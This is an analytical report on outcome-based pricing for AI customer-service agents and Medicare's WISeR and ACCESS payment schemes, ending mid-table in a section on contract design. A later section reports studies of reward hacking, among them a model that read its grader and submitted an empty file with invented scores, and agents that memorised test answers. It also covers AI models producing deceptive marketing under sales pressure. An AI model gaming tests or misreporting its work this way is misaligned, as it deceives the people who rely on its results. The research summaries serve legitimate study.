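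HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, waits longer but lets fewer things cancel the charge. According to *Understand the customer agent*, HubSpot charges only if the agent sends at least one reply that shares a source, such as a help article, or carries out an action, such as a password reset. The charge then applies unless the customer asks for a human or triggers a handoff rule within 72 hours of their last message. HubSpot still charges if an employee notices a bad answer and steps in. In an earlier version of the page, HubSpot said that any handoff to a human within 72 hours cancelled the charge. The change costs careful buyers the most because their staff step in before customers complain.

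After the 72 hours, a complaint can't reverse HubSpot's charge. If the customer writes back in the same email thread and the agent "resolves" the problem again, the buyer pays twice. The service did get cheaper in April 2026, when HubSpot switched from charging $1 per conversation to $0.50 per resolved conversation. At the 65% resolution rate HubSpot reports, the cost of 100 conversations fell from $100 to $32.50.

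Zendesk, another customer service company, doesn't rely on silence alone, but has a language model read the conversation to assess whether the agent met the request. Buyers can see the model's explanation. An older Zendesk page describes a wait of 72 hours without activity, after which AI has to confirm that the answer was relevant. This check should catch some wrong answers that the other three companies would bill for. It can't catch a plausible answer that turns out not to work, and the model belongs to the company that gets paid. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* describes a similar arrangement, in which the seller's own model assesses the result.

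Since May 2026, Zendesk has also reported two kinds of success. *Zendesk's Announcing changes to AI agent reporting (2026)* separates "verified" resolutions, which Zendesk bills for, from "contained" ones, in which no human stepped in but nothing confirmed that the customer was satisfied. The resolution rate on the buyer's dashboard used to count only verified resolutions and now counts both. If 40 of 100 conversations are verified and 20 are contained, the reported rate rises from 40% to 60%, although the agent is no better and the bill is the same. A manager who divided the bill by the new count would wrongly conclude that the price of a resolution had fallen by a third.

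Zendesk's price is harder to establish. eesel AI's *A practical guide to Zendesk automated resolutions in 2026* gives $1.50 per resolution bought in advance and $2 per extra one, but Aissist's *Zendesk AI review* says Zendesk publishes no rate. eesel AI and Aissist both sell competing or related products.

Buyers noticed early that counts could be wrong. In a 2024 thread on *Zendesk's We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, one customer with an allowance of 210 resolutions a month reported that Zendesk had counted about 1,300, many of them false, even though the customer's bot hadn't changed in years. The customer expected to pay more than $10,000 a year for a feature that used to be included in the subscription. Zendesk (2026) has since added a table of the individual tickets behind each bill, so buyers can check them.

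Counting a customer's silence as a resolution can raise the price of each solved problem. If a vendor counts 6,000 resolutions at $0.99, but 1,000 of those customers left with their problem unsolved, the buyer pays $1.19 for each problem solved. At the same rate, Salesforce's $2 price would become $2.40. None of these four contracts estimates what would have happened without the AI, so the buyer also pays for customers who would soon have found the answer on the buyer's website.

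### Why would a vendor accept the risk?

Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, report that Fin's first price was $0.99 per resolution, when the company expected each one to cost it $1.21. Its chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, said the company "actually took a hit on each resolution at the start" and that margins later reached the level of ordinary software.

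A vendor paid by results has to cover its failures from its successes:

cost per resolution = cost per conversation ÷ share resolved

Suppose a vendor charges $0.99 per resolution and each conversation costs it $0.50 to run. If the agent resolves 40% of conversations, each resolution costs the vendor $1.25, so it loses 26 cents. At 70%, each resolution costs 71 cents and the vendor makes 28 cents. It breaks even at about 51%, so a vendor that expects its agent to improve can reasonably start at a loss.

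Unlike the charities in social impact bonds, a software company learns within days whether it will be paid, and it spreads small losses over many conversations. Under the formula, the company can also profit without raising its price, either by building a better agent or by counting more conversations as resolved.

Buyers usually keep some of the risk as well. Fin's plan for companies that use another vendor's help desk costs $49 a month and includes 50 outcomes, which expire if unused. Mansfield, a software contract adviser at UpperEdge, says Salesforce's prepaid packs start at 1,000 resolutions. A buyer who pays $2,000 for a pack and gets only 600 resolutions before the contract ends has paid $3.33 for each.

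In June 2026 Salesforce agreed to buy Fin, one of its main competitors in this market, for about $3.6bn. It expected to complete the deal by the end of January 2027 (Salesforce, 2026).

### How common is it?

Two surveys from 2026 put results-based pricing at around a fifth of companies, though they covered different groups. The investment firm ICONIQ surveyed companies that build AI products and found that 23% used it, up from 18% six months earlier, according to Rike and Buchanan. The research firm Futurum Group surveyed 830 people who make software decisions, and its *Salesforce’s Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?* reports that 18.7% of enterprises used it in the first half of the year.

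Both surveys count a company if it has even one such contract, so these figures are a poor measure of how much money depends on results. They also depend on what people call an outcome. Most of the contracts above pay for a completed task, which is not an outcome in the ordinary sense of the word. The buyer of a customer service agent wants customers who stay and buy again, at a lower cost than before, and a closed conversation is a step towards that.

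The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that in 2026 OpenAI began offering some large customers the option to pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a support request. Customers who choose this option don't pay for failed attempts, but they may still pay for completed work that turns out to be useless.

### Contracts tied to sales and savings

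Some vendors charge for more than resolved conversations. Sierra, which builds customer service agents for large companies, also charges when its agent persuades a customer not to cancel or makes an extra sale, according to Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*. Unresolved conversations are free "in most cases". Retained customers and extra sales are outcomes in the full sense, although some customers who threaten to cancel would have stayed anyway.

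Sierra negotiates its rates individually and doesn't publish them, according to *Sierra AI Pricing* by Fin, a competitor. Fin also puts Sierra's setup fees at $50,000 to $200,000. If that is right, a buyer with 100,000 successes in the first year would pay an extra 50 cents to $2 for each, and would owe the setup fee even if the agent failed.

In August 2026 The Information's *How Salesforce Is Overhauling the Way It Charges for AI* reported that Salesforce was also moving towards charging for results. According to *Salesforce为例，AI改变软件“定价模式”*, a Chinese account of the report by 董, large customers can sign custom contracts that charge based on the extra revenue from deals that AI helps salespeople close, or the money saved by automating customer service. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, said he would rather charge $2 for earning a customer $20 or $40 than for finishing a call.

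Cognition, which makes an AI coding assistant, offers a guarantee instead. If it doesn't deliver engineering work worth at least what a business customer paid, it gives the customer credits of up to $10m, according to 董. The guarantee ties payment to the value of the work, which is closer to an outcome than a count of finished tasks. But somebody has to decide what the work was worth, and credits are of little use to a customer if the product doesn't suit it.

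Contracts tied to revenue again require a baseline. Suppose a retailer that normally sells $10m a month gives its sales staff an AI assistant in November, and sales rise to $12m. The vendor is due 10% of the increase. Measured against a normal month, that is $200,000. But if sales rise 15% every November, the baseline should be $11.5m and the vendor is due $50,000. If the retailer also started an advertising campaign that month, it may argue that it owes nothing.

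In guidance that 董 quotes, Stripe has warned sellers that a rise in sales may come from changes to the product, marketing or the season, and that customers may dispute the vendor's share unless the contract sets out how to divide the credit. The retailer could avoid most of these disputes by giving the assistant to half its sales teams, chosen at random.

Savings are no easier to use as a basis for payment, as American agencies found when they considered share-in-savings contracts. If a company automates half its support conversations but keeps all its staff, it has no savings to share with the vendor.

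By comparison, a fixed rule about silence is crude but leaves little room for dispute. Raje says that if a buyer disputes a charge, Salesforce can supply the transcripts to show that it applied the rules correctly. The transcripts can settle whether a conversation met the definition, but not whether the customer got help. The analyst Ian Jacobs, quoted in *Salesforce Debuts Help Agent & Outcome-Based Pricing* (Mitchell, 2026), warns that companies relying on such counts "may know what they paid for, but not what they actually got".

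### Schools and health apps

Public buyers have tried to pay for something closer to the final result. Some American school districts buy tutoring and learning software under contracts promoted by the Southern Education Foundation, a non-profit, in which at least 40% of the vendor's pay depends on what students achieve. In return, districts accept duties such as making sure that students attend enough sessions. Customer service contracts rarely need such terms because the customer makes contact first.

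These school contracts pay for learning instead of for hours of tutoring or lessons completed. But if a contract pays for growth in test scores without using a comparison group, it also pays the vendor for what children learn from their regular teachers.

Germany's public health insurers pay for approved health apps that doctors prescribe for conditions such as depression and back pain. A law that took effect in 2024 requires that, from 2026, at least 20% of an app's negotiated price depend on performance. The planned measures include how often patients use the app, how satisfied they are and how they rate their own health. Frequent use is closer to a completed task than an outcome, and patients might stop using an insomnia app because it worked. Self-rated health is closer to what insurers want, although some patients would have improved without the app.

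Germany partly answers that objection before it sets the price. To keep an app on the approved list, its maker has to show in a study that patients do better with it than without it. The maker pays for that proof once, and insurers can then use cheaper measures to watch for a decline. Medicare relies more on the payment itself, and ties some technology companies' income to savings or to changes in each patient's health.

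## What have Medicare's two results-paid technology schemes shown?

Medicare launched both schemes in 2026. Under WISeR, technology companies review doctors' requests for certain procedures and earn a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse one. Under ACCESS, companies treat people with long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, and up to half of their pay depends on how many patients reach health targets. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, is the outcome payer for both.

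WISeR has been running since January and has already drawn many complaints. ACCESS opened in July, and none of its patients has finished the year of care that Medicare pays for, so its contract terms are the only evidence for now.

### How a company earns money from a refusal

Doctors in traditional Medicare have seldom needed permission before treating a patient. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) introduced checks on 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS considers these services, which include spinal steroid injections and electrical nerve stimulators, prone to waste or fraud. Each state has one company to process the requests, and CMS encourages these companies to use AI to do so. The scheme is due to run until the end of 2031.

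A doctor can ask the company for approval in advance. If the doctor treats the patient without asking, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets the payment for refusing an advance request in four steps:

1. CMS calculates the average amount Medicare pays in that area when a patient has the treatment, leaving out the patient's own share. This is the regional benchmark.
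2. It takes off a discount equal to the share of such claims that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in that state in 2025.
3. It multiplies the rest by a payment rate of 25%.
4. It applies a quality multiplier, which is 100% for companies that earn at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for those that earn 60–84%, and 90% for those below that.

As a formula:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

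Suppose Medicare usually pays $1,000 for a procedure and denied 10% of claims for it in 2025. A company with a top quality score earns $1,000 × 0.9 × 0.25 = $225 for a refusal, and one with the lowest score earns $202.50. Neither earns anything for an approval. Courthouse News gives the share as "as much as 20%", but the current guide sets it at 25% for every service.

The discount allows for deadweight, meaning the claims Medicare would have refused anyway. Deadweight is probably small for most services, because Medicare's ordinary contractors check few claims before paying them.

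The formula doesn't account for the cost of the care a patient gets instead. Someone who is refused an injection may get physical therapy or an operation, which Medicare also pays for. If the replacement costs $600, Medicare saves $400 on treatment and pays the company $225. If it costs $900, Medicare saves only $100 but still pays the company $225, a loss of $125. On the other hand, a company earns nothing when its reviews discourage doctors from requesting useless procedures, although Medicare saves the full cost of those.

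### What stops a company from refusing too much?

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes several safeguards:

- A licensed clinician must review every request before the company refuses it.
- CMS audits the companies' decisions against Medicare's coverage rules, which WISeR doesn't change.
- A company earns at most one payment for each patient and service. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the company bears the cost of every review.
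- A company earns nothing for a refusal if the doctor wins on resubmission or someone wins an appeal. If CMS has already paid, it takes the money back.

Companies also have to waive the checks for doctors and clinics with a good record. From July 2026, those that had made at least ten requests and had at least 90% of them approved could qualify.

Under these rules, a company doesn't profit from a wrongful refusal if the doctor contests it, but it still gets paid if the doctor gives up, much as an AI vendor gets paid when a frustrated customer stops replying. A doctor who resubmits has 120 days to get the refusal reversed. Under the guide, a later request counts as new, so approving it doesn't cancel the payment for the earlier refusal. Companies can also refuse a request over technical errors or missing information, and the guide's payment conditions don't exclude these refusals.

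The quality multiplier does little to deter wrongful refusals. Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests at the prices above, and 100 of them break Medicare's rules. If it refuses only those 100 and has a top quality score, it earns $22,500. If it also refuses 100 requests that it should have approved, its score might fall into the lowest band, where it would earn $202.50 for each refusal that stands. It would still earn more in total, before the cost of handling challenges, if at least 12 of the extra 100 refusals stood.

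CMS can impose stronger penalties by withholding a company's payments, demanding a corrective action plan or ending the contract. An audit that found 100 wrongful refusals in 1,000 requests would probably lead to one of these. So patients' protection depends mostly on how often CMS audits and how willing it is to act.

The company's own clinicians review refusals. EFF (2026), the digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the scheme, adds that AI recommendations often influence the people who check them. Little is publicly known about the AI systems.

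A company also earns nothing from correct approvals, so it would lose money on every request if every doctor in the state followed the rules. If each review costs it $20, it spends $20,000 on 1,000 requests and needs 89 refusals at $225 each to break even. CMS pays its ordinary contractors for the cost of their reviews, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), so they don't have this reason to refuse requests.

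### The first months of WISeR

CMS gave companies three days to answer a normal request and two for an urgent one. Within weeks it wrote to four of the six companies about delays and other failures. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) describes the letters and the two replies that CMS released with them.

| Company and state | Problem CMS raised in early 2026 | Company's reply |
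|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and had fixed most of the causes |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after CMS had extended the deadline by a month | None in the release |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Joined about a month late; the problems were technical and didn't affect clinical review |
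| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the release |

CMS also threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer. It later required a corrective action plan from Virtix for missing the three-day limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). The companies in Oklahoma and Texas didn't receive such letters, but that isn't evidence of how well they performed. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) describes an Oklahoma rancher who used to drive to the city once each quarter for a back injection. This year he learned on arrival that he needed approval first, so he had to return about a month later and spent ten hours on the road to get one injection.

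About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished and that it hadn't had time to test it fully with doctors. CMS had decided not to delay, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. EFF found this exchange in the roughly 1,000 pages of records it published in September. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced over 800 more pages in October, including the letters to companies, in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*.

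A rushed launch explains most of these delays better than the payment formula does. A company earns nothing by leaving a request unanswered, and Innovaccer gave up any income from the requests it approved automatically. But a quick approval earns nothing either, so the companies had little financial reason to hire more staff to clear a backlog, apart from a quality score that affects at most a tenth of their pay.

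EFF reports that two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix refused more than it approved. EFF is a critic of the scheme, but its figures come from a status report in CMS's files. The figures don't include a refusal rate for each of the six companies, so we can't rank the companies.

A high refusal rate could be correct, because CMS chose these services on the suspicion that many claims for them were improper. Refusals also outnumber the patients who went without treatment, because a doctor who leaves out a document can add it and resubmit. But CMS questioned Virtix's refusals, and a company that refuses half of its requests earns far more than one that refuses a tenth. To find out whether the refusals were right, CMS would need independent doctors to review a sample without knowing what the company had decided.

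### Were patients harmed?

The best evidence is about delays. In April the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals. Procedures that had taken about two weeks to complete now took four to eight weeks for approval alone, according to Hanson. The survey is small and reflects the views of hospitals that lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure. But CMS's records also show long waits, including one request that went unanswered for 83 days.

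Doctors and clinic staff in Ohio gave similar accounts in a feedback survey about Innovaccer. One had watched three patients cry while they waited to hear about spinal repair procedures. A month's wait harms someone in severe pain even if approval eventually comes.

As Hanson points out, the letters don't establish that anyone lost medically necessary care. They also don't show how individual patients fared, and can't show how many avoided a useless or risky procedure, the benefit CMS hopes for. To weigh these effects, evaluators would need to compare patients' pain, later treatment and costs with those of similar patients in states without the scheme. None of these accounts reports how much Medicare has saved.

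Wrongful refusals could do more damage if the scheme grows. According to EFF, CMS considered adding more urgent services, including cancer treatment and air ambulances, in a June 2025 planning document.

### WISeR in Congress

CMS announced WISeR in a July 2025 notice without first submitting the notice to Congress. GAO decided on 12 May 2026 that CMS should have submitted it. GAO found that the notice was a rule because it imposed new requirements on doctors and could affect decisions on their claims. The health department, which includes CMS, had argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO did not assess whether the scheme works.

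The decision allowed a repeal vote under the Congressional Review Act, a special procedure for overturning agency rules. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 along party lines against taking up a Democratic resolution to repeal the scheme. Some Republicans also opposed the scheme. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would have banned federal money for WISeR or anything like it. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left WISeR running.

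WISeR was still operating in early December 2026. The temporary law expires on 11 December, and opponents could use the next spending bill to stop WISeR. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

### How ACCESS pays

ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions) is a voluntary scheme, open to organisations across the country and due to last ten years. A company with a doctor as medical director might coach patients through an app, monitor their blood pressure with a connected cuff or use AI to guide their exercises.

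CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets a yearly price per patient. In the first year it is $360 for high blood pressure and other early signs of heart, kidney or metabolic disease, and $420 once someone has diabetes, chronic kidney disease or established heart disease. It is $180 for either chronic muscle or joint pain or depression or anxiety. Medicare pays 80% of the price and the patient owes the rest, though a company can choose not to collect it.

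For a patient in the $360 group, Medicare's share is $288. Medicare pays half of that over the first six months, at $24 a month, and withholds the other $144 until after the year ends. CMS then calculates what share of the company's patients met all their targets. If at least 50% did, the company gets the full amount.

Commentators disagree on whether a company that misses the 50% threshold falls off a cliff or loses pay in proportion. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* settles the matter, because it gives a formula and worked examples. The reduction is proportional, and it can't exceed half of the total:

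share of full payment = share of patients who met their targets ÷ 50%, with a minimum of 50% and a maximum of 100%

The table applies this to 100 patients in the $360 group. Medicare's full share for them is $28,800.

| Patients who meet all their targets | Share of full payment | Medicare pays | Value of one more success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $14,400 | $0 |
| 20 | 50% | $14,400 | $0 |
| 30 | 60% | $17,280 | $576 |
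| 40 | 80% | $23,040 | $576 |
| 50 | 100% | $28,800 | $0 |
| 80 | 100% | $28,800 | $0 |

A company with 30 successes receives $14,400 during the year and another $2,880 after it ends. CMS can also cut the payment if more than 10% of patients start certain duplicate treatments elsewhere, such as physical therapy for the same back pain. That cut can't exceed 25%, and CMS applies only the larger of the two reductions.

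Each additional success between 25 and 50 is worth $576 to the company, twice what Medicare pays for a year of one patient's care, while additional successes outside that range are worth nothing. A company that expects fewer than 25 successes could therefore spend very little on care and still keep $144 per patient, unless CMS removes it from the scheme.

ACCESS pays a company nothing extra for successes beyond half its patients. A company confident of helping the easier half therefore has no direct financial reason to help the rest. But it can't predict exactly who will succeed, so it would be wise to aim above 50%. CMS also plans to publish each company's results, adjusted for how hard its patients were to treat, which could bring better companies more patients. The threshold stays at 50% until the end of 2027, and CMS intends to raise it later.

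### Which patients count as successes?

Most targets depend on where the patient starts. In the $360 group, a patient must either lower systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers, by 15 points or get it below 130. Someone who starts at 160 succeeds at 145. CMS says this gives companies less reason to avoid patients who are far from a healthy level. The targets aren't equally demanding, since someone who starts at 135 needs a drop of only six points. But very high readings often come down by themselves, so the patient who starts at 160 may not be harder to help.

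The number of targets probably matters more. A patient who has high blood pressure but isn't obese must lower their blood pressure and avoid gaining more than 5% in weight. A patient who is also obese and has high cholesterol must improve all three, because meeting only some of the targets doesn't count. If each improvement had a 70% chance and the chances were independent, a patient who needed all three would succeed 34% of the time. Medicare pays $360 for either patient, so companies still have a reason to prefer patients with fewer problems.

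In the two heart and metabolic groups, CMS also pays the full first-year price for patients who are already healthy by its measures if another clinician referred them. The company then only has to keep their results within the targets, which many people would have managed with their usual doctor.

Patients who quit or stop responding count as failures, so a company can't raise its success rate by losing touch with patients who are doing badly. The calculation excludes only patients who move out of the company's area or become ineligible.

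The timing of the final reading is easier to exploit. The request for applications required results from the end of the 12 months, even for patients who had met their targets earlier, to make sure that improvements lasted. CMS's later rules allow "early success reporting", which lets a company submit final results up to 90 days early for heart and metabolic conditions and up to 180 days early for pain and mental health. The success still counts if the patient gets worse afterwards.

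Blood pressure varies from day to day. If a patient has a 40% chance of meeting the target on any one reading, a company that takes three readings weeks apart and reports the best one raises the chance to 78%, assuming the readings are independent. British family doctors may have benefited from similar variation when their pay depended on patients' blood pressure. CMS collects quarterly readings and says it will use them for monitoring and audits, so it could look for patients whose pressure dipped only when the company reported.

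### What the control group can show

CMS will test ACCESS against a randomly chosen control group. When a company checks whether someone is eligible for part of ACCESS, that person has about a one in ten chance of being placed in the control group. People in the control group can't join that part for 12 months, but they keep their normal Medicare benefits.

The lottery does not affect what companies earn, and the payment formula doesn't subtract patients who would have improved anyway. If 35 of 100 patients would have met their targets with ordinary care, a company that adds nothing still earns $20,160, or 70% of the full payment. A company that helps 15 more patients meet their targets earns the full $28,800, which is $8,640 more.

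The number 35 is invented, but the control group could help CMS measure the real one. If far more than a third of similar people improve without ACCESS, CMS will know that a 50% threshold is too easy. Measuring this may take extra work, because people in the control group don't send readings to an ACCESS company. CMS plans to use claims, surveys and other data.

Putting only a tenth of people in the control group lets more patients join, but makes the comparison less precise. With 10,000 people, 1,000 of them in the control group, and success rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 3.3 percentage points. With two equal groups it would be about 2 points. The loss of precision hardly matters if enough people enroll, and CMS can change the ratio in later years.

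The lottery compares ACCESS with ordinary Medicare, not with the same care paid for by a flat fee.

The first patients joined on or after 5 July 2026, so companies can't report final results for pain and mental health before January 2027, or for heart and metabolic conditions before April. Most settlements will come later, because companies have until 60 days after the year ends to report.

### What the two payment metrics reward

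CMS wants to reduce useless treatment without losing useful treatment, but WISeR's metric counts refusals that stand. In the example, a company forgoes $225 if it wrongly approves a request and gains $225 if it wrongly refuses one, unless somebody contests the refusal. A wrong refusal mostly hurts the patient and the doctor, and CMS relies on them to report it by resubmitting the request or appealing.

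ACCESS's metric is closer to what the payer wants. When a patient's blood pressure falls and stays down, both the patient and the company benefit. The metric's main weakness is that Medicare may pay for improvements that would have happened anyway, or that last only until the company reports them. Such payments waste money but seldom leave a patient worse off than before.

Companies have much less of their income at risk under ACCESS than under WISeR. An ACCESS company keeps half its income even if every patient misses the targets, so it can pay its staff after a bad year. A WISeR company's income depends entirely on refusals, although CMS can advance it half of its expected earnings. The incentive is therefore stronger in WISeR, where a wrong decision can keep a patient from getting treatment.

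Both metrics also leave out work that matters to patients. WISeR companies must suggest suitable alternatives when they refuse a request, but they earn nothing if the patient gets one. Under ACCESS, a company must refer patients whose needs it can't meet to another clinician, even though this may reduce the number of successes it is credited with. A payer that relies on such duties has to check separately that companies fulfil them. The British government failed to do this for the minimum service in its Work Programme.

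## What changes when the provider is an AI system?

A Work Programme contractor had to meet its clients before it could sort them into green, amber and red, but software can sort customers' questions instantly and pass the hard ones to the buyer's own staff. A vendor that charges per resolution usually earns nothing for a conversation it hands over, but the buyer pays for the staff time.

This kind of cream-skimming is often milder than the old kind. A parked jobseeker might get one phone call a month, whereas a customer the software can't help is passed to a person. The cost falls mainly on the buyer, and *The Last Human Gate* (2026) gives a way to calculate it. Suppose a support team spends 100 hours on 1,000 conversations, and software takes over 800 of them. If the other 200 already took twice as long as average, they still need 40 hours. If they now take 50% longer than before, perhaps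 because customers arrive annoyed, they need 60. The vendor can truthfully report that it resolves 80% of conversations, even though the buyer saves only 40% of its support hours.

### What happened to the hard cases at Taobao

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. In August 2024 the company gave an AI agent to 302 of 647 customer service workers. The agent handled standard queries, about 6% of all chats, while the workers supervised it and handled the rest.

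The agent finished only 35% of its chats alone. The table compares its chats with similar ones that workers in the control group handled from start to finish.

| How the AI chat went | Share of AI chats | Length of chat | Rating, out of 5 | Customers who came back within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35% | −65% | −0.86 | No significant change |
| Software flagged a query as too hard | 44% | +19% | No significant change | No significant change |
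| Worker stepped in first | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (not significant) |
| Software flagged an upset customer | 9% | +41% | −0.93 | +6 points |

The last row probably overstates the harm, because it compares customers who had become upset with similar customers who mostly hadn't. But these handovers came late, and the workers who took over sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other handovers. Payment per resolution could make this worse, because the vendor loses a fee with each handover and so gains by letting the agent try once more. Customers who can't get out of the chat as a result may be the AI equivalent of parked clients.

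The workers' other chats improved slightly, becoming 1.8% shorter and earning ratings 0.09 points higher, apparently because workers switched away from them less often. But the agent had taken only a small part of the easy work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a sales team whose AI screened out uninterested customers, leaving staff with the more difficult ones. Less skilled workers became slower and reported stress, while more skilled ones felt more motivated. Tim McDougal, who leads Deloitte's contact centre practice, told Customer Experience Dive that some clients' staff now get "edge case after edge case after edge case". If a buyer keeps its old targets for staff, it will penalise them for handling harder cases.

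### Passing the test without doing the work

In one experiment, an AI model had to train a prediction program in five steps and report its accuracy. The model read the script that would check its submission and found that it never opened the program. The model then submitted an empty file with invented scores. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a weakness in the test instead of doing the task.

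*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step data and programming tasks. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate for DeepSeek-V3, which had the same initial training as R1-Zero, was 0.6%. R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison suggests, but does not prove, that reinforcement learning caused the higher rate.

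In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see one set of tests but not a second set, which combined the same features. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's scores on the hidden ones were 43 to 48 points lower. One agent, asked to write a compiler, wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised answers. The gap was smaller for stronger models and grew with project size. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking. Code written in good faith can also break when features interact, but a buyer that pays for passing the visible tests gets broken software in both cases.

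*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found hacking in newer models too, with 1.6 instances per run for GLM-5.2, 0.8 for Kimi K3, and 0.3 and 0.1 for two GPT models. GLM and Kimi nearly always hacked by checking which test questions they had failed and writing training examples to cover them. No model hacked in any run on a set of competition maths problems.

These rates depend so heavily on the task that *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) finds that a model's hacking in one setting doesn't predict what it will do in another. A buyer therefore can't assume a model with a 0% rate on a benchmark will behave as well under the buyer's contract.

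Loopholes in software are easier to close than loopholes in a welfare programme. Thaman cut exploits by 88% with simple changes, such as moving the grader's files out of the model's reach, and the models completed just as many tasks. Instructions help less than such changes. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), six of eight models still hacked sometimes after being told not to. A written policy combined with a way to report the problem eliminated hacking in six of the eight.

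### How a payment rule reaches the software

A model doesn't receive the vendor's fees, so its behaviour in these tests doesn't by itself show how a vendor will respond to a contract. The two are connected because the vendor decides how to train and instruct its models, and which version to keep.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could work. The researchers gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly different instructions and had them answer arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. Every answer earned 100 units of play money. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, while in the other, mistakes had no penalty but each token of output cost one unit, much as a vendor that charges a flat fee per conversation pays for its own computing. When a copy went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose instructions were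 a reworded version of a profitable copy's.

Both markets started with about 37% of answers correct. By the last round, accuracy was 94% in the market where mistakes cost money and 10% in the market where only tokens cost money. The copies had never received the payment rule or any feedback. In a third group, where the researchers replaced copies at random, accuracy drifted up to 67%. Some of the rise to 94% may therefore be drift, but the fall to 10% was in the opposite direction to that drift.

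A vendor may try ten versions of its agent and keep the one with the most billable resolutions. If one version discourages customers from asking again, more cases will go quiet and be billed as resolved, and the vendor may keep that version without knowing why it did well.

Contracts that tie payment to sales risk encouraging deceptive marketing. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports simulations in which a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the AI models were told to stay truthful. The simulations did not involve real customers, so they show that this can happen but not how common it is.

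### Was it the model you paid for?

A vendor can also save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. The buyer sees only the answers and can't tell from one bad answer whether this happened. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) cites a decline in how well Claude Code handled complex engineering work. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two changes in how much reasoning the software does before it answers. The paper points out that such changes raise the provider's profit. But they were also meant to make answers faster, so the case is better evidence that quality can change without the buyer's agreement than that a vendor cheated.

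Paying per success may not deter a provider from using a worse model, because the savings in running costs can outweigh the payments lost to extra failures. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) illustrates this with results from a set of 50 coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, but Opus cost about 3.4 times as much to run.

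If Sonnet costs $1 per task, each success costs the vendor $2 with Sonnet and $5.50 with Opus. A buyer with one hard problem might leave as soon as the software solves it. The vendor then gets one payment whichever model it uses, so it prefers Sonnet. If the buyer stays for many tasks, Opus brings in 11 more payments per 100 tasks but costs $236 more. The vendor will choose Opus only if the buyer pays more than about $21 per success, nearly four times what a success with Opus costs.

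If the provider swaps in a cheaper model, a buyer that can easily check an answer and try again may be happy with it. The swap does more harm when failures are expensive or hard to notice.

A contract that pays only if every task succeeds has a different weakness. A buyer that leaves after the first failure never pays, so the vendor has no reason to spend money on quality.

### A contract for a buyer who can leave at any time

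Velasevic and colleagues look for a payment rule that works whenever the buyer leaves. It has three steps:

1. A score starts at 1. After each task, the buyer multiplies it by the chance of that result with the cheap model, divided by the chance with the promised one. In the example, a success multiplies the score by 0.50/0.61 = 0.82, and a failure by 0.50/0.39 = 1.28.
2. When the buyer leaves, it checks the score. If the score is 1 or less, the results fit the promised model at least as well as the cheap one, and the buyer pays a fixed sum. If the score is higher, it pays nothing.
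3. The parties set that sum high enough to make the promised model more profitable for the vendor, whatever rule the buyer uses to decide when to leave.

After ten tasks, the vendor needs at least six successes to be paid. An honest vendor would fall short about a third of the time through bad luck. To protect it, the parties can choose a number α (alpha) between 0 and 1, and the buyer then refuses payment only if the score is above 1/α. An honest vendor then loses its payment with probability at most α, no matter when the buyer leaves.

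The table works this out for a buyer who will leave after exactly ten tasks, which cost an honest vendor $34 to run.

| α | Successes needed | Honest vendor goes unpaid | Vendor that swaps models still gets paid | Payment needed to deter the swap |
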